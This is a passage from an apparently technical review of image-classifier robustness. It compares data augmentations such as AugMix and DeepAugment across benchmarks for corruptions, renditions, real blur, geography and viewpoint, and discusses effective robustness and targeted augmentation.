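ImageNet-C applies most of its corruptions uniformly across the picture. In real fog, distant objects fade more than near ones, and a moving camera blurs near objects more than distant ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, made 20 corruptions, most of which take the scene's geometry into account. Their fog gives each pixel the colour

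$$I = R\,t + A(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where $R$ is the original colour, $A$ the colour of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the fog's thickness. If $\beta$ is 0.1 per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 61% of its own colour and one 20 metres away keeps 14%. ImageNet has no record of distances, so the researchers estimated them with another neural network.

Methods rank in broadly the same order on the resulting test, ImageNet-3DCC, as on ImageNet-C, but some advantages shrink or disappear. ANT has a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C but about the same mCE on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helps much less on ImageNet-3DCC than on ImageNet-C.

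This is a weaker test of unfamiliarity than ImageNet-C-bar, because Kar and colleagues aimed for realism rather than difference. Several of their corruptions are 3D versions of ones in ImageNet-C. Another, colour quantisation, reduces the number of colour levels, as AugMix's posterising operation does.

They also tested transfer on a different task, estimating which way each surface in a scene faces. Training on ImageNet-C's 2D corruptions reduced the error on those corruptions by 10%, but on the more realistic 3D corruptions by only 3%. Adding 3D corruptions to the training increased the reduction on 3D corruptions to 12%.

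The gains disappear on *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of objects generated by a diffusion model. Stylized ImageNet, AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment all did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50 or worse. These images are not corrupted photographs, so the result shows a limit of the methods but not how they handle a new kind of noise or blur.

### The case for held-out corruptions

Mintun and colleagues compare corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. Both sets are tiny, with about ten basic operations for training and 15 corruptions for testing. Researchers who develop successive methods against the same 15 corruptions can easily overfit to them, even if each paper follows the benchmark's rules.

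The usual remedy in machine learning is to tune on one set and keep another for the final test. ImageNet-C has separate corruptions for tuning, but they closely resemble its test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues argue that the two sets should be dissimilar, so that success on the test set is evidence of more general robustness.

Testing on a second benchmark can change the conclusion about a method. For example, the filter replacement that Yang and colleagues added to AugMix helped on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-C-bar. Results on ImageNet-C alone would have suggested that it clearly improved general robustness.

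However, a fixed set of corruptions can stop being unfamiliar as new augmentations are developed. In *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024) train networks on images with a striped wave added to each colour channel. The waves have random directions, frequencies and strengths, and are meant to cover frequencies that ordinary augmentations miss. One of their tests is ImageNet-C-bar, which includes single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves. At least those two corruptions resemble the training waves, so they don't test this method on unfamiliar corruptions, just as motion blur didn't for AugMix.

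## Do the gains reach renditions, real blur, new places and new viewpoints?

The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar may be unfamiliar, but they are still software effects on ordinary test photographs. Real images can differ from the training set in other ways, such as being cartoons, being out of focus or showing objects from other countries. AugMix and DeepAugment clearly help with artworks and help less with real blur. AugMix also helps with bad weather. Neither method does much for new places, new viewpoints or photographs selected because a network gets them wrong.

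Much of the evidence comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduces four new test collections and also uses an existing one, ImageNet-A. Nearly all its comparisons of augmentations use a single architecture, ResNet-50.

### Renditions

ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, so networks trained on it see few paintings or drawings. To build ImageNet-R, the researchers gathered the kind of picture that the annotators had left out:

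1. Choose 200 ImageNet classes that are common in art and easy to tell apart. (A cartoon Norwich terrier looks much like a cartoon Norfolk terrier.)
2. Search for them, mainly on Flickr, with added words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami" or "toy".
3. Have paid annotators pick the images that show the right object, and have graduate students check the result.
4. Add line drawings from an earlier collection, ImageNet-Sketch, without its duplicates and all-black images.

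The finished set has 30,000 images. The table shows error rates, in percent, on these renditions and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Training | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
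| Ordinary, with the larger ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 |

AugMix lowers the error on renditions by 5.0 points and DeepAugment by 6.1. Together they lower it by 10.7, almost the sum of the two. Either method alone helps about as much as switching to ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters. The combination also lowers the error of a much larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% to 47.9%. The best ResNet-50 still mislabels more than half of the renditions.

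Gains on synthetic shifts carry over to the natural shift in ImageNet-R, although Taori and colleagues' comparison of 204 models had suggested that such transfer is rare.

PixMix helps less on renditions than on corruptions. In the PixMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues lowered the error on renditions by 3.7 points, from 63.8% to 60.1%, compared with 16.7 points on the corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar. Style transfer did better on renditions, with an error of 58.5%, and AugMix without its consistency loss did worse, at 61.7%. Cutout and CutMix improved accuracy on ordinary photographs but raised the error on renditions to 64.8% and 66.5%, respectively.

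Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, later tested 48 ResNet-50 models with the same software and image processing. Their results for AugMix, DeepAugment and the combination are within about a tenth of a point of the original figures. The models appear to be the ones the original researchers released, so this confirms the measurements but does not independently replicate the training. Accuracy on the full ImageNet-Sketch collection also rose, from 24.1% with ordinary training to 28.5% with AugMix, 29.5% with DeepAugment and 32.6% with both.

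The comparison also included ten models trained with modern recipes designed mainly for clean accuracy. They scored between 35.9% and 43.0% on ImageNet-R, compared with 41.0% for AugMix and 42.3% for DeepAugment. A good general recipe can match either method alone on renditions, but none of the ten models reached the scores of the two methods combined (46.8%) or NoisyMix (45.8%).

### Real blur

*The Many Faces of Robustness* compares ImageNet-C's simulated blurs with real ones, using a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes called Real Blurry Images. The photographs came from Flickr searches for the class names together with the word "blurry". The next table gives error rates in percent, with ImageNet-C's four blurs averaged.

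| Training | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| Style transfer | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary, with the larger ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 |

Methods that help with synthetic blur also help with real blur, and they rank in nearly the same order on both. The researchers concluded that ImageNet-C is a reasonable stand-in for real corruptions.

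However, DeepAugment and AugMix together lower the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on photographs with real blur. Synthetic blur also exaggerates the advantage of augmentation over a larger network, ResNet-152. AugMix lowers the error by 11 points on synthetic blur and ResNet-152 by only 7, but on real blur the reductions are 4.3 and 4.4 points.

With 1,000 images, an error rate has a margin of error of about three points. The 7-point gain is too large to be chance, but the error counts for AugMix, DeepAugment and ResNet-152 differ by at most two photographs. The photographs also have no sharp versions, so it is unclear how many of the errors are due to blur. This set is the paper's only test of real corruptions, and it covers only blur, while ImageNet-C also simulates noise, weather and compression.

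### Camera faults and bad weather

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) later tested other real corruptions in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, switching the ceiling lamps on and off and varying the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, includes pictures that are too dark, too bright or noisy because of the camera.

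These are the accuracies of several models on the test photographs, in percent:

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | 27 manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3, ordinary training | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 |

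The augmented ResNet-50 gains 21 points under automatic exposure and 11 under manual settings, far more than ResNet-152 does. EfficientNet-B3 does better still without either method and with fewer than half as many parameters as ResNet-50. (Baek and colleagues list a larger training set, ImageNet-21K, for the augmented model, which would make the comparison unfair. This is probably a mistake, since the model that *The Many Faces of Robustness* describes was trained on ordinary ImageNet.)

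Another experiment in the same paper seems to contradict this result. The researchers briefly retrained a ResNet-50 twice, once with simple augmentations, such as colour changes, and once with DeepAugment and AugMix added. Adding the two methods raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on the camera photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. The most likely explanation is that this retraining used only about 1,000 pictures, while the released model had learned from augmented versions of the whole ImageNet training set. Adding the methods late and on little data may be enough to improve results on ImageNet-C but not on real camera photographs.

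Photographs of a screen also leave out much of what happens in a real scene, such as light reflecting from a solid object.

The best evidence on weather comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *OOD-CV-v2* (2023). They searched the web for unusual photographs of ten kinds of object, including cars, boats and sofas, and kept those that differed from the training images in mainly one respect. A car might be in snow, in a strange setting, or painted to look like something else. They then fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with each augmentation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

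| Training | Familiar images | Weather | Setting | Texture | Shape | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9 | 71.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Style transfer | 81.2 | 69.8 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 65.6 | 75.6 |
| AugMix | 84.5 | 74.5 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| PixMix | 85.3 | 75.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 76.0 |

AugMix gains 3.0 points on weather and PixMix gains 4.1, more than either gains on familiar images. Both also help a little with unusual settings, but neither makes much difference when the object has a new shape or pose.

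### New places

Objects themselves can differ from place to place, as can how they look in a photograph. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested this with StreetView StoreFronts, a set of shop fronts that an object detector cropped from Google's street photographs. The task is to classify each shop front as one of 20 types of business, such as a bakery, bank or pharmacy. The labels come from Google Maps listings, with help from machine-learning models and human annotators.

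The 200,000 training images show shops in the United States, Canada and Mexico, photographed in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes only the year, the camera or the country. These are the error rates in percent:

| Training | No shift | Older camera | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 57.4 |
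| Style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

An older camera or an earlier year hardly changes the error, but testing on French shops instead of North American ones doubles it with every method. AugMix lowers the error on French shops by 1.3 points, but it also lowers the error on North American shops by about half as much. DeepAugment raises both errors. French shops have different architecture and designs, and presumably signs in another language, and distorting the training images can't supply any of these.

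This test is hard to repeat because the researchers could keep each copy of the dataset for only 30 days. For the same reason, they tested only augmentations on it, not larger or pretrained networks.

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tests models on two collections of images of household objects. DollarStreet has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 images from six regions. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between Europe, where the models did best, and Africa, where they did worst.

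| Training | GeoDE | DollarStreet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| CutMix | 4.4 | 16.1 |
| AugMix | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| "Deep AugMix" | 5.2 | 13.5 |

AugMix narrowed the recognition gap between Europe and Africa by 1.9 points on GeoDE and 0.9 on DollarStreet. "Deep AugMix", presumably the combination with DeepAugment, narrowed the gap on one dataset and slightly widened it on the other. These results come from one model per method, and a gap could narrow because recognition got worse in Europe rather than better in Africa.

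New data made a much larger difference. When Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet images, the gap on DollarStreet's test images fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. The gap on GeoDE also fell, from 4.9 to 1.6 points, although the retraining used no GeoDE images.

### New viewpoints

DeepFashion Remixed tests robustness to changes in how people take pictures. *The Many Faces of Robustness* builds it from an existing collection of clothing photographs labeled with each garment's size in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. The 48,000 training images all have the same value for each label, such as medium size and a side or back view. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these values.

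A picture can show several of the 13 types of garment, so the score is mean average precision, where higher is better. For each type, this measures how well the network ranks pictures that contain that type above those that don't.

| Training | No shift | Average of eight shifts | Garment not worn | Small garment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6 | 55.1 | 50.5 | 39.4 |
| Random Erasing | 78.9 | 56.4 | 53.4 | 39.9 |
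| DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 38.3 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 37.6 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 39.4 |
| Ordinary, with the larger ResNet-152 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 40.0 |

AugMix raises the average score on shifted images by 2.2 points, but it raises the score on unshifted images by 2.8. The network has become better at recognising clothes in general, and the shifts still lower its score by at least as much as before. The same is true of the other methods. On heavily hidden garments, Random Erasing scored 42.6, slightly below style transfer at 43.2, even though it should prepare a network for partly hidden garments.

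The one large improvement within this average is on garments that nobody is wearing, where AugMix gains 6.8 points and style transfer gains 7.9. A larger network gains 7.2 points there without any special augmentation, so the improvement may also reflect better general recognition.

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) introduced a harsher test of viewpoint, ImageNet-V+, which has 100,000 computer-generated pictures of 1,000 synthetic objects. An algorithm searches for the camera positions from which networks fail to recognise each object. All 40 models compared, including ones trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, lost much of their accuracy from these positions. This result shows worst cases, since most photographs are not taken from angles chosen to make an object hard to recognise.

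### Photographs selected to be hard

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Its makers collected candidate images and kept only those that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. The remaining photographs are unaltered and often in focus, but the usual cues, such as a typical background, tend to be missing or misleading.

Augmentation barely helps with them. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, ResNet-50's accuracy was 2.2% with ordinary training, 2.0% with style transfer, 3.5% with DeepAugment, 3.8% with AugMix and 3.9% with both DeepAugment and AugMix. The larger ResNet-152 reached 6.1%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet, raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.4%, though it had hardly helped with renditions.

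Even these small gains can be overstated, because the selection process puts some models at a disadvantage. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, the original ResNet-50 scored 0.03%, presumably because the images were selected using that network or one very close to it. Another ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 1.85%. AugMix scored 3.65%, so comparing it with the original model would make its gain look about twice as large as it really is. PixMix reached 6.3%, while modern training recipes did far better than any of the augmentations discussed here, reaching up to 16.7%.

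### Is texture the right explanation?

*The Many Faces of Robustness* attributes augmentation's gains on renditions to reduced texture bias. The same idea could explain why augmentation fails elsewhere. French shops and differently photographed clothes have ordinary textures, so reducing texture bias would not help with them.

If this is right, networks that rely more on shape should do better on renditions. Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias with the cue-conflict test, where a score of 1 means the network always classifies by shape.

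| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 36.2 |
| AugMix | 0.30 | 41.0 |
| DeepAugment | 0.39 | 42.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 46.8 |
| NoisyMix | 0.32 | 45.8 |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 41.6 |
| Stylized images only | 0.81 | 40.2 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.72 | 34.8 |

The first four rows fit the explanation perfectly, but the last four do not. A network trained with the modern recipe relies on texture even more than one trained in the ordinary way, yet it does slightly better than AugMix on renditions. The two models with the strongest preference for shape do worse than AugMix, although their low accuracy on ordinary photographs could explain this. Across all models without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with a combined score for renditions, sketches and stylized images. Part of that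 correlation is built in, because style transfer is designed to make texture useless.

The photographs of objects with unusual textures test the texture explanation more directly, and the results fit it poorly. AugMix lowered classification accuracy on them by 0.5 points and PixMix raised it by 0.3, while both clearly helped with weather. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that augmentation improves robustness to texture, as they did in the first version of their benchmark, *OOD-CV* (2021). Their results on other tasks support this better. AugMix raised accuracy at estimating which way an object faces from 51.4% to 56.7% on unusual textures. Those networks had no ImageNet pretraining, which may have left more room for improvement.

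The evidence better fits a broader version of the explanation, in which augmentation helps when the medium, focus, exposure or weather changes a familiar object's surface appearance. It does little when the object itself is different or faces another way, since AugMix and DeepAugment mostly leave the object and its orientation unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues' pose experiments also suggest that changes in shape and pose need a different remedy from changes in weather. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with NeMo, a network that represents objects in three dimensions. NeMo was more accurate on new shapes (51.7% against 43.5%) and new poses (56.9% against 45.2%), but about as accurate as ResNet-50 in unusual weather. Adding AugMix to NeMo raised its accuracy in unusual weather from 49.8% to 56.7%, without losing the advantage on shape and pose.

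## Do the gains survive a comparison at equal accuracy?

Networks that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted ones too. AugMix lowers ResNet-50's error on clean ImageNet images by 1.5 points, so part of its gain on a shifted test may come from higher clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues corrected for clean accuracy and found that most robustness methods add nothing beyond what it predicts on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, however, DeepAugment combined with AugMix keeps a gain of at least ten points. Researchers disagree about how far each result generalises.

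### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues argue that accuracy on shifted images alone is a poor measure of robustness. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on shifted images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point better on the shifted images, but it has lost almost all of its ten-point lead. They therefore compare each model with ordinary models that have the same accuracy on the standard test set.

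Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with clean accuracy $x$ typically has. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected value:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy typically score 66% on the shifted images, and those with 90% clean accuracy score 78%, then the first model in the example has an effective robustness of 9 points and the second has −2 points.

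To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues fit a straight line to the accuracies of models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. They first convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because this makes the relationship more linear. On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large as one from 50% to 55%.

A method can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse, if it lowers clean accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness. For a model $f'$ made by applying a robustness method to $f$, it is the plain change in shifted accuracy:

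$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

A useful method should make both numbers positive, but adversarial training often doesn't. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a model gets credit for a video frame only if it also labels up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 models averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness there, but their accuracy was 8.5 points lower than the ordinary model's.

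### What 204 models show

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 had ordinary training, 86 used a robustness method such as AugMix, DeepAugment or adversarial training, and others were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

Most of the test conditions are synthetic. The natural shifts include ImageNet-A, frames from two video collections, and two new sets of photographs:

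- ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure about a decade later. Nothing about its images is meant to be different, but accuracy still falls by 11 to 14 points.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, often in unusual poses or from unusual viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

Among ordinary models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 1.00. An $r^2$ of 1 means that all the points lie on a straight line. For ObjectNet, the $r^2$ is 0.95. ImageNet-A doesn't follow this pattern because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises very quickly with clean accuracy.

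The table shows some of the results. All the models except the last are ResNet-50s. The corruption column averages over a broader set of corruptions than the 15 in ImageNet-C.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 44.7 | −1.10 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 48.2 | −0.54 |
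| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 74.6 | 47.9 | 0.55 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| Ordinary, with the larger ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 47.8 | 0.27 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raise accuracy on corrupted images by 16.7 points, but on ImageNetV2 the model does almost exactly as well as its clean accuracy predicts. DeepAugment alone has the best result among the ResNet-50 models here, 1.5 points above the ordinary one. Some of that gap may be chance, since three other ResNet-50 models with ordinary training range from −0.56 to −0.02.

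Taori and colleagues then checked whether models that are robust to corruptions also have effective robustness on natural shifts. These are the correlations, leaving out models with ordinary training:

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| Frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 |
| Frames from YTBB-Robust | 0.52 |

The claim that synthetic robustness rarely transfers is based on the correlations for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The ImageNetV2 correlation needs some care, though, because almost every model lies within about two points of the trend, which leaves very little effective robustness to predict.

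The video results are more encouraging. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust's frames by 6.3 points, with an effective robustness of 5.4 points. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.0 points. Neither model did noticeably better than the trend on ImageNetV2.

A stronger correlation would not show that training on a corruption causes natural robustness. Brightness changes had the highest correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 of any corruption, at 0.56, but a ResNet-50 trained on them had an effective robustness of −0.28 points there.

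Raw accuracies can make the gains look better than they do at equal accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 models and found that scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, with Stylized ImageNet and adversarial attacks as the main exceptions. Since they did not subtract the trend with overall accuracy, general improvements in accuracy could explain much of this correlation.

### Does more data do better?

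Only training on larger and more diverse datasets gave effective robustness on several natural shifts. Even then, the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. The largest was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. A ResNeXt trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.2.

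More training data alone does not seem to be enough to improve effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. Reducing the number of classes had the same result.

Measuring effective robustness this way is also a problem when models have different training data, because an image that is unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet may be ordinary for one trained on pictures from the web. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, corrected for accuracy on several standard test sets, chosen to cover the training data of all the models. This shrank the apparent advantage of models like CLIP, which learn from captioned web images. The earlier study may overstate the advantage of extra data for the same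 reason. Comparisons between AugMix, DeepAugment and ordinary training on ImageNet avoid this problem, since all three start from the same photographs.

### The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* argues against a strict division between synthetic and natural robustness. It cites the gains on renditions as clear evidence that robustness methods can help with natural shifts, and the gains on real blur as further support for synthetic benchmarks.

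Part of the disagreement is about wording. *The Many Faces of Robustness* was responding to an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper, which had results only for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The published version makes the weaker claim that there is "often little to no transfer" from current synthetic shifts to natural ones. Because this claim allows for exceptions, a single counterexample doesn't refute it, as it would a claim that transfer never happens.

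The two groups also agree about ImageNet-R. In an appendix, Taori and colleagues added DeepAugment to their comparison. Models trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 10.2 points for ResNet-50 and 11.2 points for the larger ResNeXt-101.

The ResNet-50 result can be checked without fitting a trend, because the combined model and the ordinary one are almost equally accurate on photographs of the same 200 classes. The combined model's error on renditions is still 10.7 points lower, so almost none of this gain can come from better clean accuracy. Better clean accuracy can't explain the seven-point gain on real blur either, because the combined model is slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on clean ImageNet images.

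The case for AugMix alone is weaker. An ordinary ResNet-152 does about as well as AugMix on renditions and has a similar error on photographs. One larger network gives only a rough idea of the trend, but the comparison suggests that AugMix's gain on renditions is no more than an ordinary improvement in accuracy on photographs would bring.

Corruption robustness also correlated more strongly with effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a dataset of renditions, than on ImageNetV2. The correlation on ImageNet-R was only 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among those that used a robustness method other than adversarial training.

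Researchers still disagree about how far the ImageNet-R result generalises. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gives no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On the video frames, it did about as well as training on a mixture of four corruptions, which gave 4.8 points of effective robustness on YTBB-Robust. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, augmentation also helped little on photographs of shop fronts and clothing. Both papers recommend testing on several kinds of shift.

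ImageNetV2 itself may also exaggerate the drop in accuracy. *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites an analysis by Engstrom and colleagues, who found a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2's makers selected its images. They estimated that correcting this bias reduces the drop to 3.6 points. If they are right, most of the drop is an artefact that no augmentation could be expected to remove. However, Taori and colleagues cite experiments in which people did about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original test set. A problem with ImageNetV2 also would not explain the lack of gains on ObjectNet.

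### Can similarity explain the conflict?

Mintun and colleagues suggest that both groups may be right about their own test sets. In their experiments, augmentation helped most with corruptions that looked like the augmented images. If this is also true of real images, the gains should carry over to natural shifts that resemble the synthetic ones and disappear on others.

This fits most of the results. Real blur looks like simulated blur. Video frames often have motion blur and compression, which could explain why training on JPEG images helped on video. Renditions have unusual colours and textures, as DeepAugment's images do. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs with no visible degradation, so distorted training images don't resemble them. ObjectNet changes the scene and the pose, which neither method imitates.

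This explanation is plausible but so far untested. Mintun and colleagues did not study real-world shifts, and it is easy to see a resemblance after learning which methods worked. A proper test would first measure how similar the augmentations are to several natural shifts, then use that similarity to predict the gains. Their distance measure could be a starting point, but they designed it for transforms that can be applied to any image, and a collection like ObjectNet has no undistorted originals to compare with.

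### Later large comparisons

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, and controlled exactly how the training and test images differed.

They describe each image $x$ by a list of attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, such as an object's shape and colour or the hospital that made a tissue slide. One of these attributes is the label. The probability of an image and its attributes is then

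$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\,p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second is what images with that combination look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that a shift changes only the first factor. For a network that has to recognise shapes, they consider three such changes:

- Spurious correlation: in training, nearly all squares are red and nearly all hearts are blue, but in the test any shape can have any colour.
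- Low-data drift: the training set has only a few red shapes, but red is as common as other colours in the test.
- Unseen data shift: the training set has no red shapes at all.

Augmentation can help by supplying the missing combinations. Recolouring a blue heart gives a convincing red heart, so colour changes should help if colour shifts. Random colour changes were indeed essential on two datasets of simple coloured objects, but they reduced accuracy on Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a network wastes capacity when it learns to ignore variation that does not occur in the test data.

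The standard ImageNet augmentation generally improved accuracy under all three shifts. AugMix (without its consistency loss), RandAugment and AutoAugment gave more variable results and did poorly when the training set was small. Pretraining on ImageNet was often the strongest method, but not on the two realistic datasets. On Camelyon17, augmentation was among the best approaches for unseen hospitals. On iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs from automatic cameras, changing the architecture helped more with unseen locations.

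In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Choi and colleagues extended this work to simultaneous shifts, such as a spurious correlation combined with an unseen style. They trained over 100,000 models with 26 methods and concluded that simple augmentations performed best overall on both synthetic and real-world datasets. Their averages for ResNet-18, in percent, are less clear-cut. In the "controlled" datasets, the researchers created the shifts themselves. The real-world datasets are Camelyon17, iWildCam and a collection of satellite images from different regions and years.

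| Training | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Standard ImageNet augmentation | 69.3 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 66.5 |
| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |

Augmentation clearly helps on the controlled datasets when training starts from scratch. Without pretraining, all four augmentations did worse than the plain network on the real-world datasets, although AugMix's two-point deficit is within the reported uncertainty. With pretraining, AugMix gained 6.5 points.

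Much of AugMix's advantage disappears when it is compared with standard augmentation, which most robustness papers include in their baseline. AugMix beats standard augmentation by 1.6 to 3.2 points in three of the four columns and is slightly behind in the fourth.

Neither of these large studies compares models at equal clean accuracy. Both report how much accuracy under shift changes relative to a plain network, which is closer to relative robustness. Jeon and colleagues found that every augmentation improved ResNet-18 even without a shift, so at least part of the gain is probably a general improvement.

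Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, corrected for clean accuracy by dividing each model's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on clean ones. Across 326 models, they found that larger training sets improved most measures of quality, including robustness to corruptions. They grouped models by broad training strategy, so the study provides little evidence about AugMix or DeepAugment in particular.

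Dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy also doesn't fully correct for differences in clean accuracy. In Taori and colleagues' results, this ratio is 0.38 for AlexNet, 0.55 for ResNet-50 and 0.61 for ResNet-152, all with ordinary training. A better classifier therefore gets a higher ratio even without a robustness method. Effective robustness instead compares a model with ordinary models that are equally accurate.

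## Is an augmentation designed for a known shift better than a general one?

AugMix and similar methods distort images in many ways, in the hope that some of the distortions will help with an unknown later shift. In targeted augmentation, someone works out what changes between settings, such as the background in a camera's images or the stain on a tissue slide, and randomises only that. This usually works better than general augmentation when the person has identified the right change. On tumour slides from a new hospital, a targeted method reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the best general augmentation in the same study.

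### Which features should an augmentation change?

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, sort the features of an image by whether they help to identify the class and whether they vary between settings. A setting here is the source of an image, such as one camera or one hospital. These are examples from photographs of wild animals taken by fixed cameras:

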